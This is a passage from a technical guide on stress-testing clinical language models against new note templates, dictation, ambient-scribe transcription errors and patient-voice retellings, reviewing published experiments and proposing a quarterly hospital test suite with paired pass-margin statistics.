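Rabaey and colleagues also found that abbreviated notes were slightly harder for software to process. They trained small classifiers to detect symptoms. F1 for shortness of breath was 0.962 on full notes and 0.944 on compact ones. For pain it was 0.814 and 0.794, and for nasal symptoms it hardly differed. But they trained separate classifiers for each style, whereas a hospital that changes its template would be using a model trained on the old notes, so its F1 could drop more.

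### A template that removes the context

Some templates shorten a note so much that they change its content. *DeVisE* includes 1,001 intensive care admission notes in two versions. The raw version has the patient's history, medications and examination, while the template version lists only age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs. In one example, the raw note describes a woman with stage IV lung cancer who is short of breath. The template version gives her oxygen saturation but doesn't mention the cancer.

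Eight models used each version to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Their average accuracy rose from 0.62 on the raw notes to 0.84 on the template notes. This rise may not mean that the template made the predictions more useful, because only 7% of the patients died and predicting survival for everyone would give an accuracy of 0.93. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.93 on the template notes, and its other scores suggest that it predicted survival for almost everybody.

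Average recall fell from 0.69 on the raw notes to 0.58 on the template notes, even though accuracy improved. Average recall appears to give equal weight to patients who died and patients who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. The models had become worse at telling the two groups apart. A hospital that tests a new template on a rare outcome could easily draw the wrong conclusion if it looks only at accuracy.

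The researchers also asked the models to sort patients into four equal groups by length of stay. Average accuracy was 0.29 on the raw notes and 0.26 on the template notes. Both are so close to the 0.25 expected from guessing that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of format.

*DeVisE* also reports "flips", but these are predictions that changed when the researchers altered a vital sign, for example by raising a heart rate from 94 to 120, rather than the note's format. Mortality predictions flipped in an average of 4.4% of cases with raw notes and 21.9% with template notes. Such a flip can be correct, because the altered note describes a sicker patient.

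A few pairs of notes in which the deciding fact changes are a useful addition to a format test. A model that ignored vital signs would never change its answer when a template moved them, so it would pass the format test with a flip rate of zero. The added pairs would expose this flaw, because the model's answer would stay the same when it should change.

### Typing errors and missing words

The first research on altered clinical text made smaller changes than new templates. In 2021, Moradi and colleagues tested 16 kinds of noise on ClinicalBERT, ClinicalXLNet and ClinicalELMo, three early language models trained on hospital notes. Seven kinds altered characters, as in "symtpoms", and nine altered words, for example by abbreviating or repeating them. On average, one change lowered a model's score by about 4 to 9 points, depending on the model and the task, and four changes lowered it by 9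 to 15.

The researchers also asked ten people with medical training whether the altered text kept its meaning. A majority of the raters judged that it did in 87% of the samples with noise that the researchers expected to be harmless. The figure was only 30% for samples with deleted words, negated sentences, changed word order or synonyms. The researchers had expected this and already corrected or discarded such samples by hand in their main experiment.

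Later studies suggest that newer models are less affected by at least some of this noise. Abbreviations lowered ClinicalBERT's scores by between 5.6 and 9.9 points in 2021, but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's aggregation score by about one point in the 2026 benchmark. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested typing errors, homophones (such as "decease" for "disease") and missing words. The models had to judge the sentiment of tweets, classify medical abstracts by disease and answer questions about medical notes, so only one of the tasks used notes. The study reports that performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases. Those cases count each experiment several times, once for each measure of performance. With one measure per experiment, the results were:

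| Change to the text | Better | Stable | Worse | Much worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

"Stable" means a fall of less than 5%, and "much worse" means a fall of more than half. Removing words did the most harm, which makes sense because it can remove facts. The highest level removed half the words, far more than a new template normally would.

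Reference answers need checking too, as one of the improvements shows. An abstract about gallbladder cancer had the reference label "digestive system disease", and a model lost credit for calling the cancer a neoplasm, which is also true. When the researchers altered words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the text became less informative, so the model gave the expected label and its score went up.

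A model that handles random noise well may still fail on a new template. Typing errors affect different words in each note and usually leave the fact that determines the answer intact. But a template can move, rename or abbreviate the same fact in every note, so a single weakness can cause hundreds of errors.

### How far the results apply to newer models

These experiments cover several generations of models. Moradi and colleagues tested models from around 2019 and 2020, and the newest models in *DeVisE* date from 2025. Joshi names two of the models only as GPT and Llama in the main text, so it is hard to know how well the results apply to current versions. GPT-5 is the newest model in ClinicNumRobBench, and developers have released stronger ones since.

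A drop in a small open model's score doesn't show that a current frontier model's score will also drop. On retrieval, UltraMedical lost 23 points with the note-style text, while GPT-5 lost about one. But newer models aren't always more robust. On aggregation, GPT-5 lost 16 points and the older GPT-4.1-mini lost 11.

The results for small models still matter to hospitals that run one on their own computers to protect patients' privacy. For any other model, the published figures are mainly useful for choosing which tasks to test first, such as counting and comparing values across records. Once a hospital has a set of checked pairs, it can test each new model on them without repeating the conversions and fact checks.

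## Experiments that convert notes and visits through speech

Rewriting a note into a new template takes one step, but sending it through speech takes several, and each can change a fact before the clinical language model receives the note. A hospital running this test needs to save the output of every step to tell whether a wrong answer came from the recording, the speech recognition, the drafting or the clinical language model.

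Dictation and ambient scribes need different simulations. To simulate dictation, the hospital converts an existing note to speech and uses ASR to turn it back into text. An ambient scribe has no note to start from, so the simulation begins with a conversation between a doctor and a patient.

### Reading a note aloud

1. Choose a typed note with reference answers and mark the parts that a clinician would dictate. Nobody reads out three pages of imported laboratory results.
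2. Write the spoken version. "BP 142/84" becomes "blood pressure one forty-two over eighty-four", and the script includes spoken commands such as "new paragraph".
3. Have a person or a synthetic voice read the script, and record it.
4. Transcribe the recording with the hospital's own ASR software and settings, including any step that adds punctuation or turns spoken numbers into digits.
5. Put the transcript back beside the imported parts, then run the frozen clinical language model on the original note and the dictated version.

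ASR can replace a rare word with more common ones that sound similar. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a public collection of acted visits, gives the example of "hydronephrosis", a swelling of the kidney, which came out as "high flow nephrosis". ASR can also drop short words, get a dose wrong or type a spoken command into the note instead of carrying it out. If that happens with "add my acne template", a command mentioned in the same paper, the note lacks everything the template would have added.

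A synthetic voice is cheap and can read a thousand notes identically every quarter. But it probably pronounces drug names more clearly than a tired doctor, and it doesn't hesitate or correct itself. The hospital can check whether this matters by having a few clinicians read some of the same notes. If the ASR makes far more errors on their recordings, the synthetic voice makes the test too easy.

Even when a clinician reads a typed note aloud, most of its wording stays the same. A doctor who dictates from scratch might use fuller sentences or order the facts differently. The simulation therefore tests the effect of transcription errors better than it tests the effect of dictation style.

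It helps to give the clinical language model the spoken script as typed text too, because this version has the spoken wording without any transcription errors. Suppose the model's accuracy is 95% on the original notes, 94% on the scripts and 90% on the ASR transcripts. The loss then splits into two parts:

95 − 90 = (95 − 94) + (94 − 90)

The spoken wording accounts for one point and the transcription errors for four. A better microphone might recover some of those four points, but not the one lost to the spoken wording.

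### What word error rate misses

Engineers usually judge a transcript by its word error rate. They align it with a correct reference transcript and count the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). If the reference has N words,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a clinician dictates the nine-word sentence "The patient does not have chest pain on exertion".

| Transcript | Word errors | WER | Finding |
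|---|---|---|---|
| The patient does have chest pain on exertion | 1 deletion | 11% | Reversed |
| The patient doesn't have chest pain on exertion | 1 substitution, 1 deletion | 22% | Unchanged |

The harmless transcript has twice the WER of the dangerous one. Omitting one "not" from a 600-word note would add less than 0.2 percentage points to WER, too little to notice in an average over many notes.

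For a stress test, checking the words that decide each answer is more useful than measuring word error rate (WER). For example, the hospital can count how often transcription preserves "not" when the question is about chest pain, or the dose when it is about warfarin. WER is still an easy way to notice that a microphone or a software update has made transcription worse.

### Turning a visit into a note

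The ambient simulation sends a conversation through the scribe's usual stages of recording, ASR, drafting and editing, then gives the note to the clinical language model. Two people act out the visit, or a language model writes the conversation and synthetic voices speak it. The hospital can add noise to the recording and can skip the editing if its clinical language model normally receives unedited drafts.

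Each stage can add its own errors, and for each there is a comparison that isolates them.

| Stage | Errors it can add | Comparison that isolates them |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Facts that nobody says aloud | The conversation against the case description |
| Recording | Speech that is too quiet or covered by noise | The same conversation with clean and noisy audio |
| ASR and speaker labels | Wrong or missing words, or a doctor's question attributed to the patient | The ASR transcript against a human one |
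| Drafting | Omissions, unsupported statements, facts in the wrong section | A draft made from the human transcript, against the conversation |
| Editing | Facts deleted by mistake or added from memory | The draft against the edited note |
| Clinical language model | Wrong answers from a correct note | Its answers on notes that a clinician has checked |

To find the cause of an error, the tester changes one stage and holds the others fixed. Suppose the model gives the wrong dose for a simulated visit. The tester replaces the ASR transcript with a human transcript, drafts the note again and asks the same question. If the answer is now right, the transcription probably caused the error. If the answer is still wrong, the tester can check whether the draft contains the right dose.

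Drafting models can write different notes from the same transcript. *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025) examines this by having 12 models repeatedly draft notes from a conversation with the same prompt. A hospital can run the same check before it adds noise. If five drafts from one clean transcript already lead to different answers, a single noisy draft reveals little about the effect of noise.

The simulation should also use the hospital's own scribe if possible, because products can make different types of errors. Biro et al. (2025) found about three errors per draft in both products they tested, but the types of error differed significantly.

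A paired test also needs a conventional note for the same visit. A clinician can write one from the recording, which is accurate but slow. Or the hospital can start with an old note and have someone write a conversation from it, so that the test can reuse the note's reference answers. But the writer may put every fact from the note into the conversation, including findings that a doctor would never say aloud, and the scribe would then omit less than it does in real visits.

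### Public collections of acted visits

Clinics don't routinely record visits, and privacy makes real recordings hard to share, so most public collections use actors or invented conversations. ACI-BENCH has 207 role-played visits. Yim and colleagues list two other public collections: PriMock57, with 57 role-played visits, and MTS-Dialog, with about 1,700 short conversations that its creators wrote from sections of clinical notes. They also list a set of 9,875 real dictations with their notes, but it isn't public.

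ACI-BENCH contains three kinds of visits. In 55 visits, the doctor gives commands to a virtual assistant. In 40, the doctor addresses a scribe directly, for example by dictating the examination findings after the visit. The other 112 are ordinary conversations. The 40 visits with a scribe come with both a human and an ASR transcript, and the 112 conversations come with the original ASR transcript and a corrected one. A hospital can therefore measure how ASR errors affect its own model without recording anything, by drafting a note from each version and asking the same questions about both.

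Yim and colleagues edited the ACI-BENCH reference notes to delete passages with no basis in the conversation, such as vital signs, normal examination findings and the reasons for ordering a test. This is fair when testing a scribe, which can't write down what nobody said. But real notes contain this material, so a clinical language model that did well on the ACI-BENCH notes could still struggle with a hospital's own.

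Acted visits can also be too easy to transcribe. *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test* describes a simulation in Bristol that varied the patients' communication style, accents and speech impairments. *Perspective*, a paper on auditing medical scribes, argues that audits need speech from a wide range of patients and clinicians because transcription errors affect some groups more, including people with speech disorders.

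In the *Annals* study of 11 scribes, only one of the five visits had speakers in masks, according to NEJM Clinician. If the notes for that visit scored badly, the cause could be the masks or a hard case. To separate the two, researchers need the same visit with and without masks.

### The paired acoustic stress test

In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 272 acted visits from five specialties, about 52 hours in total. They made noisy copies of each recording, so every comparison involved the same patient saying the same words.

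They used two types of noise. The first, which they call ambient noise, came from recordings of an office, a cafeteria and traffic. The second was other people talking. They added each at three levels, measured by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR in decibels = 10 · log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise)

At 15 decibels (dB), the speech has about 32 times the power of the noise. At 10 dB it has 10 times the power, and at 5 dB about three times. The researchers chose this range to represent settings from quiet clinics to chaotic emergency departments.

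OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 transcribed every recording. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B then turned each transcript into a structured record with a list of clinical facts, safety flags and one of three urgency levels. The models, prompt and settings stayed the same throughout, and both models produced their most probable output to reduce random variation.

To create the reference answers, GPT-5.2 broke the human transcripts into individual facts, and physicians corrected the list and added what was missing. Jiang and colleagues then used several measures:

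- WER and the rate of inserted words.
- Negation errors: the share of visits in which at least one finding switched between present and absent in the transcript.
- Triage match: the share of visits with the same urgency level as the clean recording produced.
- New under-triage: the share of visits that noise made seem less urgent than they were.
- New false flags: the share of visits in which noise added a critical safety flag that the reference didn't support.
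- Error propagation: the number of new factual errors for every 100 extra word errors.
- Unsafe outputs: GPT-5.2 scored each record from 1 to 5 against the reference, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe. A 2 means at least one major error that could plausibly increase the patient's risk, such as a missing warning sign.

The main results, in percent, were:

| Noise level | WER, ambient noise | Unsafe, ambient noise | Unsafe, other people talking |
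|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 15 dB | 17.3 | 27.2 | 66.9 |
| 10 dB | 18.0 | 25.7 | 78.7 |
| 5 dB | 20.6 | 40.4 | 91.5 |

At the mildest level, ambient noise raised WER by only 0.71 percentage points but doubled the share of unsafe outputs. Jiang and colleagues describe the share as nearly doubling, but their percentages correspond to 37 and 74 of the 272 visits.

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but its counts allow a rough check. In the case least favourable to the claim, all 37 unsafe visits would have become safe under noise while 74 others became unsafe. Even then, by a standard test for paired results, an imbalance this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The dip from 74 to 70 unsafe visits at 10 dB could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it depends on which important words the noise happened to cover.

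An increase of 0.71 points in WER could also matter clinically. The visits averaged about 11 minutes. If the speakers said 1,600 words in that time, the increase is about 11 extra word errors per visit, and one wrong dose among them could make the record unsafe. WER also doesn't show whether noise changes which words are wrong. If noise removes ten errors and adds ten others, WER stays the same.

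The paper's abstract attributes much of the danger to small changes that reverse clinical meaning. In one example, a patient says she doesn't see a circular rash and the transcript loses the "don't". But at the mildest level of ambient noise, the share of visits with a negation error rose only from 19.1% to 20.2%, which is three more visits. That can't account for most of the 37 additional unsafe outputs, unless visits that already had a negation error gained more such errors. Other changes probably mattered more. In the paper's other examples, two hours of pain became two days, and three or four flights of stairs became three or four steps.

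Some of the other measures probably exaggerate the effect of noise. At the mildest ambient level, 44.1% of visits gained a new false flag, although the judge rated only 27.2% of the records unsafe. The outputs gained about 273 factual errors for every 100 extra word errors under mild ambient noise. Both measures include errors that appear under noise but don't subtract errors that disappear. A language model can give a slightly different answer after any change to its input, even a harmless one, so both would rise above zero without a real decline. The unsafe rate doesn't have this problem because it is based on the totals under each condition.

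The urgency level hardly changed, matching the clean version in 93.0% of visits with mild ambient noise and 91.5% with the loudest. A hospital that measured only the flip rate for triage would have seen about 7% and might have concluded that the system handled noise well, even though the number of unsafe records doubled. A stress test therefore needs to check the facts in the record as well as the final decision.

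Other people's speech did far more harm because the ASR transcribed it as part of the visit. At 5 dB, WER was 54.7%, and inserted words rose from 3.0% to 14.6% of the reference transcript's length. In one of the paper's examples, the transcript of a conversation about an ankle also included a question about blood in the stool and a statement that the speaker took metformin, a diabetes drug. A clinical language model that later extracted medications from such a note would list metformin, and nothing in the note would show that another person had said it.

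### The mitigation and its cost

Jiang and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage without retraining either model. They had Qwen3-235B attach a word-for-word quotation from the transcript to each safety-relevant field. A second pass by the same model removed anything the transcript didn't support. Finally, a simple program discarded any quotation that didn't appear exactly in the transcript and blanked high-stakes fields that had no quotation left.

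In tests at the loudest noise level, unsafe outputs fell from 40.4% to 33.5% with ambient noise and from 91.5% to 71.0% with other people talking. Both rates remained far above the 13.6% for clean recordings.

The method can remove statements that the language model invented, but it can't detect transcription errors. If the patient said "two hours" and the ASR transcribed it as "two days", the quotation "two days" matches the transcript and passes every check. A quotation about the stranger's metformin also matches the transcript and passes.

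Jiang and colleagues deliberately accept a less complete record, since a blank is usually safer than an invented allergy. But they don't report how many true facts the method removed, or what it does to a clean recording. The blanks also change the content that a clinical language model receives, and a model that interprets an empty allergy field as "no allergies" would introduce a new error.

Other limitations also weigh against applying the percentages to a particular hospital. The visits were acted, and the noise was added afterwards, so nobody raised their voice or moved closer to the microphone to be heard. The test used one ASR system and one drafting model, while commercial scribes may use better microphones or software that separates speakers. GPT-5.2 was the judge and had also prepared the first version of the reference facts. The physicians corrected those facts, which reduces the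 problem, but they did not check the judge's scores.

### Errors inserted into the transcript

A simpler method is to skip the audio and edit the transcript directly. The tester can delete a "not", change "hypertension" to "hypotension" or replace a dose, then draft a note from each version. This makes it easy to study one kind of error at a time, but the tester has to decide how often to insert each kind. Noisy audio produces a mixture of errors, including some that testers would not think to insert.

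*Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation* (Latif, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight note generators with controlled edits of this kind. SOAP is a common note layout with sections for the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. The drafting model recovered from the inserted error in 38.6% of cases, often because the conversation contained the same information elsewhere. If a patient denies fever once and later says that her temperature has been normal all week, losing the first "no" may do no harm. Reversed negations and medical words that sound alike were more likely to reach the note when nothing else in the conversation contradicted them.

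Repetition helps, but it doesn't protect most facts. It may help least with a dose or an allergy, which a patient may mention only once. A hospital designing simulated visits could have the deciding fact come up once in some visits and several times in others. If every actor repeats the dose, the test will overstate the scribe's safety.

Latif and colleagues also show that the number of invented facts a tester finds depends on what the draft is compared with. They first compared the facts in each draft with a clinician's note, then checked any extra facts against the transcript. The transcript supported 92% of these extra facts, which would otherwise have been counted as inventions. Omissions ranged from 8.5% to 24.0% across the eight generators, while contradictions ranged from 6.2% to 7.9%. The choice of drafting model therefore affected missing facts much more than contradictory ones.

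### Cases retold in a patient's voice

Speech changes the wording of a case even when the transcription is perfect. A clinician might write "no hallucinations", while a patient might say the same thing in a long sentence about what she does and doesn't see. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) used text alone to test how much such differences affect a model's answers.

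The researchers took 1,000 case descriptions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell each one in three ways: a clinician's account, a patient's account that focused on money and work, and a patient's account with family, tradition and bodily metaphors. A second check confirmed that each retelling contained all the original facts. Three physicians also reviewed 300 of the 3,000 retellings and found no missing or altered facts.

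Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the exam question for each version. Their average accuracy was 63.5% on the clinician's version, 54.6% on the version about money and work, and 53.1% on the third version. Overall, accuracy was 9.6 percentage points lower in the patient's voice (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0). All 12 models did worse, and larger models weren't noticeably less affected than smaller ones.

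One case concerned a man with Pick's disease, a form of dementia. The clinician's version recorded no hallucinations, and eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In one patient's version, he said he didn't see "phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of the 11 then chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations, as if he had reported seeing them.

Singh and colleagues acknowledge a confound in the experiment, which is that they generated the clinician's version at a temperature of 0.25 and the patients' versions at 0.90. Temperature controls the randomness of a language model's output, so the patients' versions may have been less orderly for reasons unrelated to voice. The patients' versions were also in the first person and more than twice as long, and most added some clinically relevant detail. The researchers found no sign that length or added detail explained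 the loss, but they did not generate a plain retelling at 0.90. They therefore claim only that the models were sensitive to these retellings.

They also tried to close the gap. The table shows average accuracy (in percent) and the average gap (in percentage points) for the 11 models that could complete every method.

| Method | Clinician's version | Patients' versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5 | 54.7 | 9.8 |
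| Ignore the patient's voice | 63.2 | 54.7 | 8.5 |
| Ignore the voice and reason step by step | 66.3 | 58.7 | 7.7 |
| Extract the facts into fixed fields first | 56.4 | 51.5 | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a clinical vignette first | 63.3 | 58.6 | 4.7 |

Extracting the facts into fields and rewriting them as prose closed about half the gap, but the fields did so by making the answers worse for every version. They had no place for home remedies or exposures, for example. A checkbox template can also drop details that a diagnosis depends on.

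The rewriting step, like an ambient scribe, turns a patient's words into clinical prose. These results suggest that a clinical language model might do better with a scribe's note than with a raw transcript of the visit. But the rewrites of patients' accounts also contained invented details. In 34% of them, the model gave a numerical age that the patient hadn't stated, and half of those ages were wrong by eight years or more. Between a fifth and a third contained a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that wasn't in the account. Commercial scribes probably use stronger models than these, so they may invent details less often.

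### From the scribe's errors to the reader's errors

Most of these experiments end before their output reaches a clinical language model. Jiang and colleagues scored a structured record, and Latif and colleagues scored a draft note. Singh and colleagues did test models that process clinical text, but the input was a patient's account with an exam question. A hospital's model usually receives a note that a clinician or scribe has already put into clinical language.

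The scribe results apply best to extraction. If a note contains the wrong dose, a model that extracts it correctly will still give the wrong dose for the patient. The effect on risk prediction is harder to guess. When a model uses the whole note, one wrong fact may hardly change its prediction, but an invented heart attack may change it a lot. Clinicians would also catch some of the errors when editing notes before signing, a stage that neither Jiang and colleagues nor Latif and colleagues included.

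The patient-voice result applies best to hospitals that run small open models on text with much of the patient's own wording, such as unedited transcripts or patient portal messages. It applies less well to signed notes. The drafts that Cho and colleagues examined contained almost as many lay terms as clinical ones but were still written in a clinician's format.

A hospital can fill the gap by adding its own model to the end of the acoustic test and scoring each answer separately against the note and the visit. For example, it could simulate 200 visits and ask the model for the current warfarin dose in each.

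| Result | Clean audio | Noisy audio |
|---|---|---|
| Note contains the right dose | 196 | 184 |
| Note contains the right dose, but the model gives another | 5 | 6 |
| Model gives the right dose for the patient | 191 | 178 |

For simplicity, the example assumes that the model never gives the right dose when the note contains the wrong one. Noise reduces the number of correct answers by 13, but in 12 of those cases the note was already wrong when the model received it. Retraining the model would barely help this hospital, which needs to fix the microphone, the ASR or the drafting. If the notes had been right in 196 visits under both conditions and the model had still given 13 fewer correct answers with noise, the problem would be how it handles the wording or layout of the noisy notes.

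## Designing and scoring a quarterly stress suite

A hospital that has built paired tests for one new template can reuse them in a stress suite, which is a fixed collection of such tests. The hospital sets the pass rules in advance, and staff run the suite on a schedule and after known changes.

No published standard seems to exist for a quarterly hospital stress suite. Under official guidance, hospitals should test their AI tools locally, but they set the testing interval and pass rules themselves. The design here is therefore a proposal. Guidance or hospital practice supports some of its parts, but the case counts come from ordinary statistics and invented examples.

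### What official guidance asks for

The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) writes practical frameworks for using AI in health care. Their joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025, recommends that hospitals regularly test AI tools, compare their outputs with known values and decide who is responsible for monitoring. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask whether the vendor is willing to validate it on a sample that represents local use. As part of that validation, the hospital could ask the vendor to run its model on notes in the hospital's own templates.

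The Joint Commission and CHAI set no fixed interval for checks. They recommend checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with administration or documentation. That distinction is hard to apply to some clinical language models. A coding model looks administrative, but if its codes feed a list of patients due for a diabetes check, a missed code can affect care. The two organizations also advise hospitals to keep in contact with vendors, because a model update might require an unplanned check.

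This guidance is voluntary. So is the certification the Joint Commission has since built on it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certification covers how an organisation monitors and validates its tools, not the tools themselves. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation on the coalition's newer playbooks, recommends performance alerts, a process for reporting incidents and criteria for retiring a tool. It suggests annual vendor reviews but doesn't mention quarterly tests.

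The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some software from that definition in 2016, and the FDA revised its interpretation of the criteria in January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). A hospital therefore needs to find out whether its model is a device. For models that are, the FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025) asked for public comment on how to detect changes in a model's inputs and outputs. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists triggers for reassessment among the topics. The FDA stated that the request didn't communicate proposed or final regulatory expectations, so it doesn't require anyone to test every quarter.

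NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls for ongoing audits of clinical documentation and for organisations to collect and analyse their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It gives no frequency, and it covers scribes rather than the models that process their notes, although some scribing products also assign clinical codes. Pilots can last up to four months, which would give a hospital time to collect real scribe notes for its suite. NHS England plans to publish more guidance during 2026 and 2027, including some on evaluation and monitoring.

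The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) comes closest to describing a suite. It recommends that health systems require monitoring at a defined interval, specify the measures and set thresholds that trigger a formal re-evaluation. It doesn't supply the interval or the thresholds, and it says best practice for monitoring generative AI is still developing. Kellogg and colleagues, who proposed monitoring models by capability, also write that hospitals still have to define how often to evaluate and what error rate should raise an alarm. They expect statistical quality control to help.

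### How Stanford monitors its models

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that already has several parts of a stress suite. The system, Stanford's ChatEHR, lets language models process a patient's whole record. Its seven "automations" each apply a fixed prompt to fixed types of data. One screens for patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and another for infections after surgery.

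For each new automation, staff build a set of test cases, each containing the patient's identifier, the relevant record, the prompt and clinician-confirmed labels. They rerun these cases whenever the vendor updates or withdraws the underlying model, and use the results to choose a replacement. They also periodically re-extract some of the same patients' records and compare them with the originals. Shah and colleagues write that this comparison reveals failures in data retrieval and changes in documentation.

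The repeated extraction is a good way to catch a data feed that has started dropping a section. It is probably weaker at catching a new template, because a note signed last year usually keeps its old layout. To test the model on the new layout, staff need new notes or old ones converted to it.

Stanford also asks clinicians whether they agree with the model's suggestions. They agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions and 77.9% of those for surgical co-management, in which another specialist helps care for a surgical patient. But this feedback covers only the patients the model flagged. Suppose a model flags 100 patients a month and clinicians agree with 81. After a template change, it flags 50 and they agree with 41. Agreement has risen to 82%, although the model now finds about half as many suitable patients. A stress suite can detect these missed patients if it includes cases the model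 should flag.

Shah and colleagues add clinicians' verdicts to the test cases, which keeps the cases current with little extra work. These additions come from flagged patients too, so a hospital using this method should also label some notes that the model didn't flag.

Fixed cases worked less well for ChatEHR's chat window, where clinicians can ask anything, so staff sample real sessions instead. Software that checked 719 summaries against the records found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. A stress suite has the same limitation as fixed cases, since it can only test tasks defined in advance.

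The monitoring that Shah and colleagues describe has no quarterly schedule, pass margin or paired test of old and new formats.

### The parts of the suite

The order of the decisions matters because a hospital that collects notes before choosing its tasks may find that few of the notes contain the fact it needs. If it sets the pass margin after seeing the results, it can choose one that the model meets. The table uses the warfarin dose task from the robustness specification above.

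| Decision | Invented example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Task and harm | Extract the current warfarin dose. A wrong dose is worse than a blank. | Xian and colleagues recommend starting from the task |
| Formats | Today's typed notes, a template due in March, notes from the hospital's scribe | Proposal |
| Cases | 700 recent notes from 700 patients, 100 of them without a dose | Shah and colleagues use clinician-confirmed cases. The numbers are a proposal. |
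| Conversions | Every note in every format, with the dose checked by a person | Published experiments convert notes and check samples. Checking every deciding fact is a proposal. |
| Measures | Accuracy, flip rate, critical errors, results by subgroup | Experiments use these separately. Combining them is a proposal. |
| Pass margin | A loss of at most three percentage points | IHI recommends thresholds. The number is a proposal. |
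| Owner | The medication safety pharmacist | Joint Commission and CHAI advise naming who is responsible |
| Action on failure | Delay the template, or have staff check every dose | IHI recommends a formal re-evaluation. The specific actions are a proposal. |

The same 700 original notes can serve every format. Testing two new formats takes 1,400 conversions, but clinicians need to write the reference answers only once unless a conversion changes the content. If two clinicians spend three minutes each on a note, labelling the 700 notes takes 70 clinician-hours.

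The suite should include formats the hospital plans to adopt as well as those already in use. The team designing a template usually has a draft weeks before the launch, which is enough to convert notes to the new format. The suite can drop a format once no department uses it, although old notes in that format may stay in the records for years, and a model that summarises long histories will still process them.

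Accuracy and flip rate need separate columns in the results because a flip from one wrong dose to another leaves accuracy unchanged but shows that the model is unstable. If 3% of answers flip between two identical runs of the original notes, a 4% flip rate on the new template is little cause for concern.

Results by subgroup can reveal a problem that the average hides, for example in one clinic or among patients who speak through an interpreter. But a suite of 700 cases might include only 70 from such a group. If the new format changes whether the model is right in 8% of those cases, the margin of error for the change in accuracy is nearly seven percentage points. Because a hospital can't hold so small a group to a three-point margin, it can instead have someone read every new error in the group, and collect more cases if the errors have a common cause.

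### Setting the pass margin

The pass margin should depend on how much harm errors cause. Suppose the model processes 40,000 notes a year. A loss of three percentage points means 1,200 more wrong or missing doses. If a pharmacist checks every dose and catches 95% of the errors, 60 of them get through. The hospital has to decide whether 60 is acceptable. A model whose output nobody checks would need a much smaller margin.

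A margin limits how much accuracy a model can lose in a new format, but a model that was already inaccurate can stay within the margin. The hospital therefore also needs a minimum accuracy, such as 90% in every format.

Because the suite contains only a sample of notes, the measured loss may differ from the true one. The pass rule should allow for this by using a 95% confidence interval. Let n be the number of pairs, L the pairs that the model gets right only in the old format (lost), and G those it gets right only in the new one (gained). Then

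change in accuracy = (G − L) / n

standard error = √(L + G − (L − G)² / n) / n

95% interval = change ± 1.96 × standard error

The model passes if the lower end of the interval is above the negative of the margin. Clinical trials use the same logic to show that a cheaper drug isn't much worse than the standard one.

Suppose the hospital tests three draft templates on the same 400 cases. The model is right on 376 of them (94%) in the old format, and the margin is three percentage points.

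| Template | Lost | Gained | New accuracy | Change | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 8 | 90.0% | −4.0 | −6.7 to −1.3 | Fail |
| B | 10 | 8 | 93.5% | −0.5 | −2.6 to +1.6 | Pass |
| C | 16 | 12 | 93.0% | −1.0 | −3.6 to +1.6 | Fail |

For template A, the standard error is √(32 − 256/400) / 400, or 1.4 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is about 2.7.

Templates A and C both fail, but the hospital should respond to them differently. The whole interval for A is below zero, so the template almost certainly does some harm, and the hospital should look for the cause. The interval for C includes both no loss and a loss larger than the margin, so more cases could show whether the loss is within the margin. With 800 pairs and the same rates, the interval for C would be about −2.8 to +0.8, and the model would pass.

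The hospital should decide beforehand whether it allows such an extension. A model whose true loss is exactly three points has about a 2.5% chance of passing one test. If staff draw fresh cases after each failure, its chance of passing at least one of four tests is nearly 10%.

The formula is an approximation that works badly when few answers change. If L and G are both zero, the interval has zero width, even though 400 cases can't prove that the template could never do harm. When fewer than about ten pairs change, a statistician should use a method designed for small counts.

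### How many cases the suite needs

A small suite often fails a model that the new template hasn't harmed. Statisticians call the chance that such a model passes the power of the test, and they usually aim for at least 80%. Let D be the share of pairs in which the model is right in only one of the two formats, and let M be the margin. If the template does no net harm, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is roughly

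n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / M²

If D is 8% and M is three percentage points, the suite needs 7.84 × 0.08 / 0.0009, or about 700 pairs. With 400 pairs, the unharmed model would pass only about 56% of the time.

| Pairs right in only one format | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
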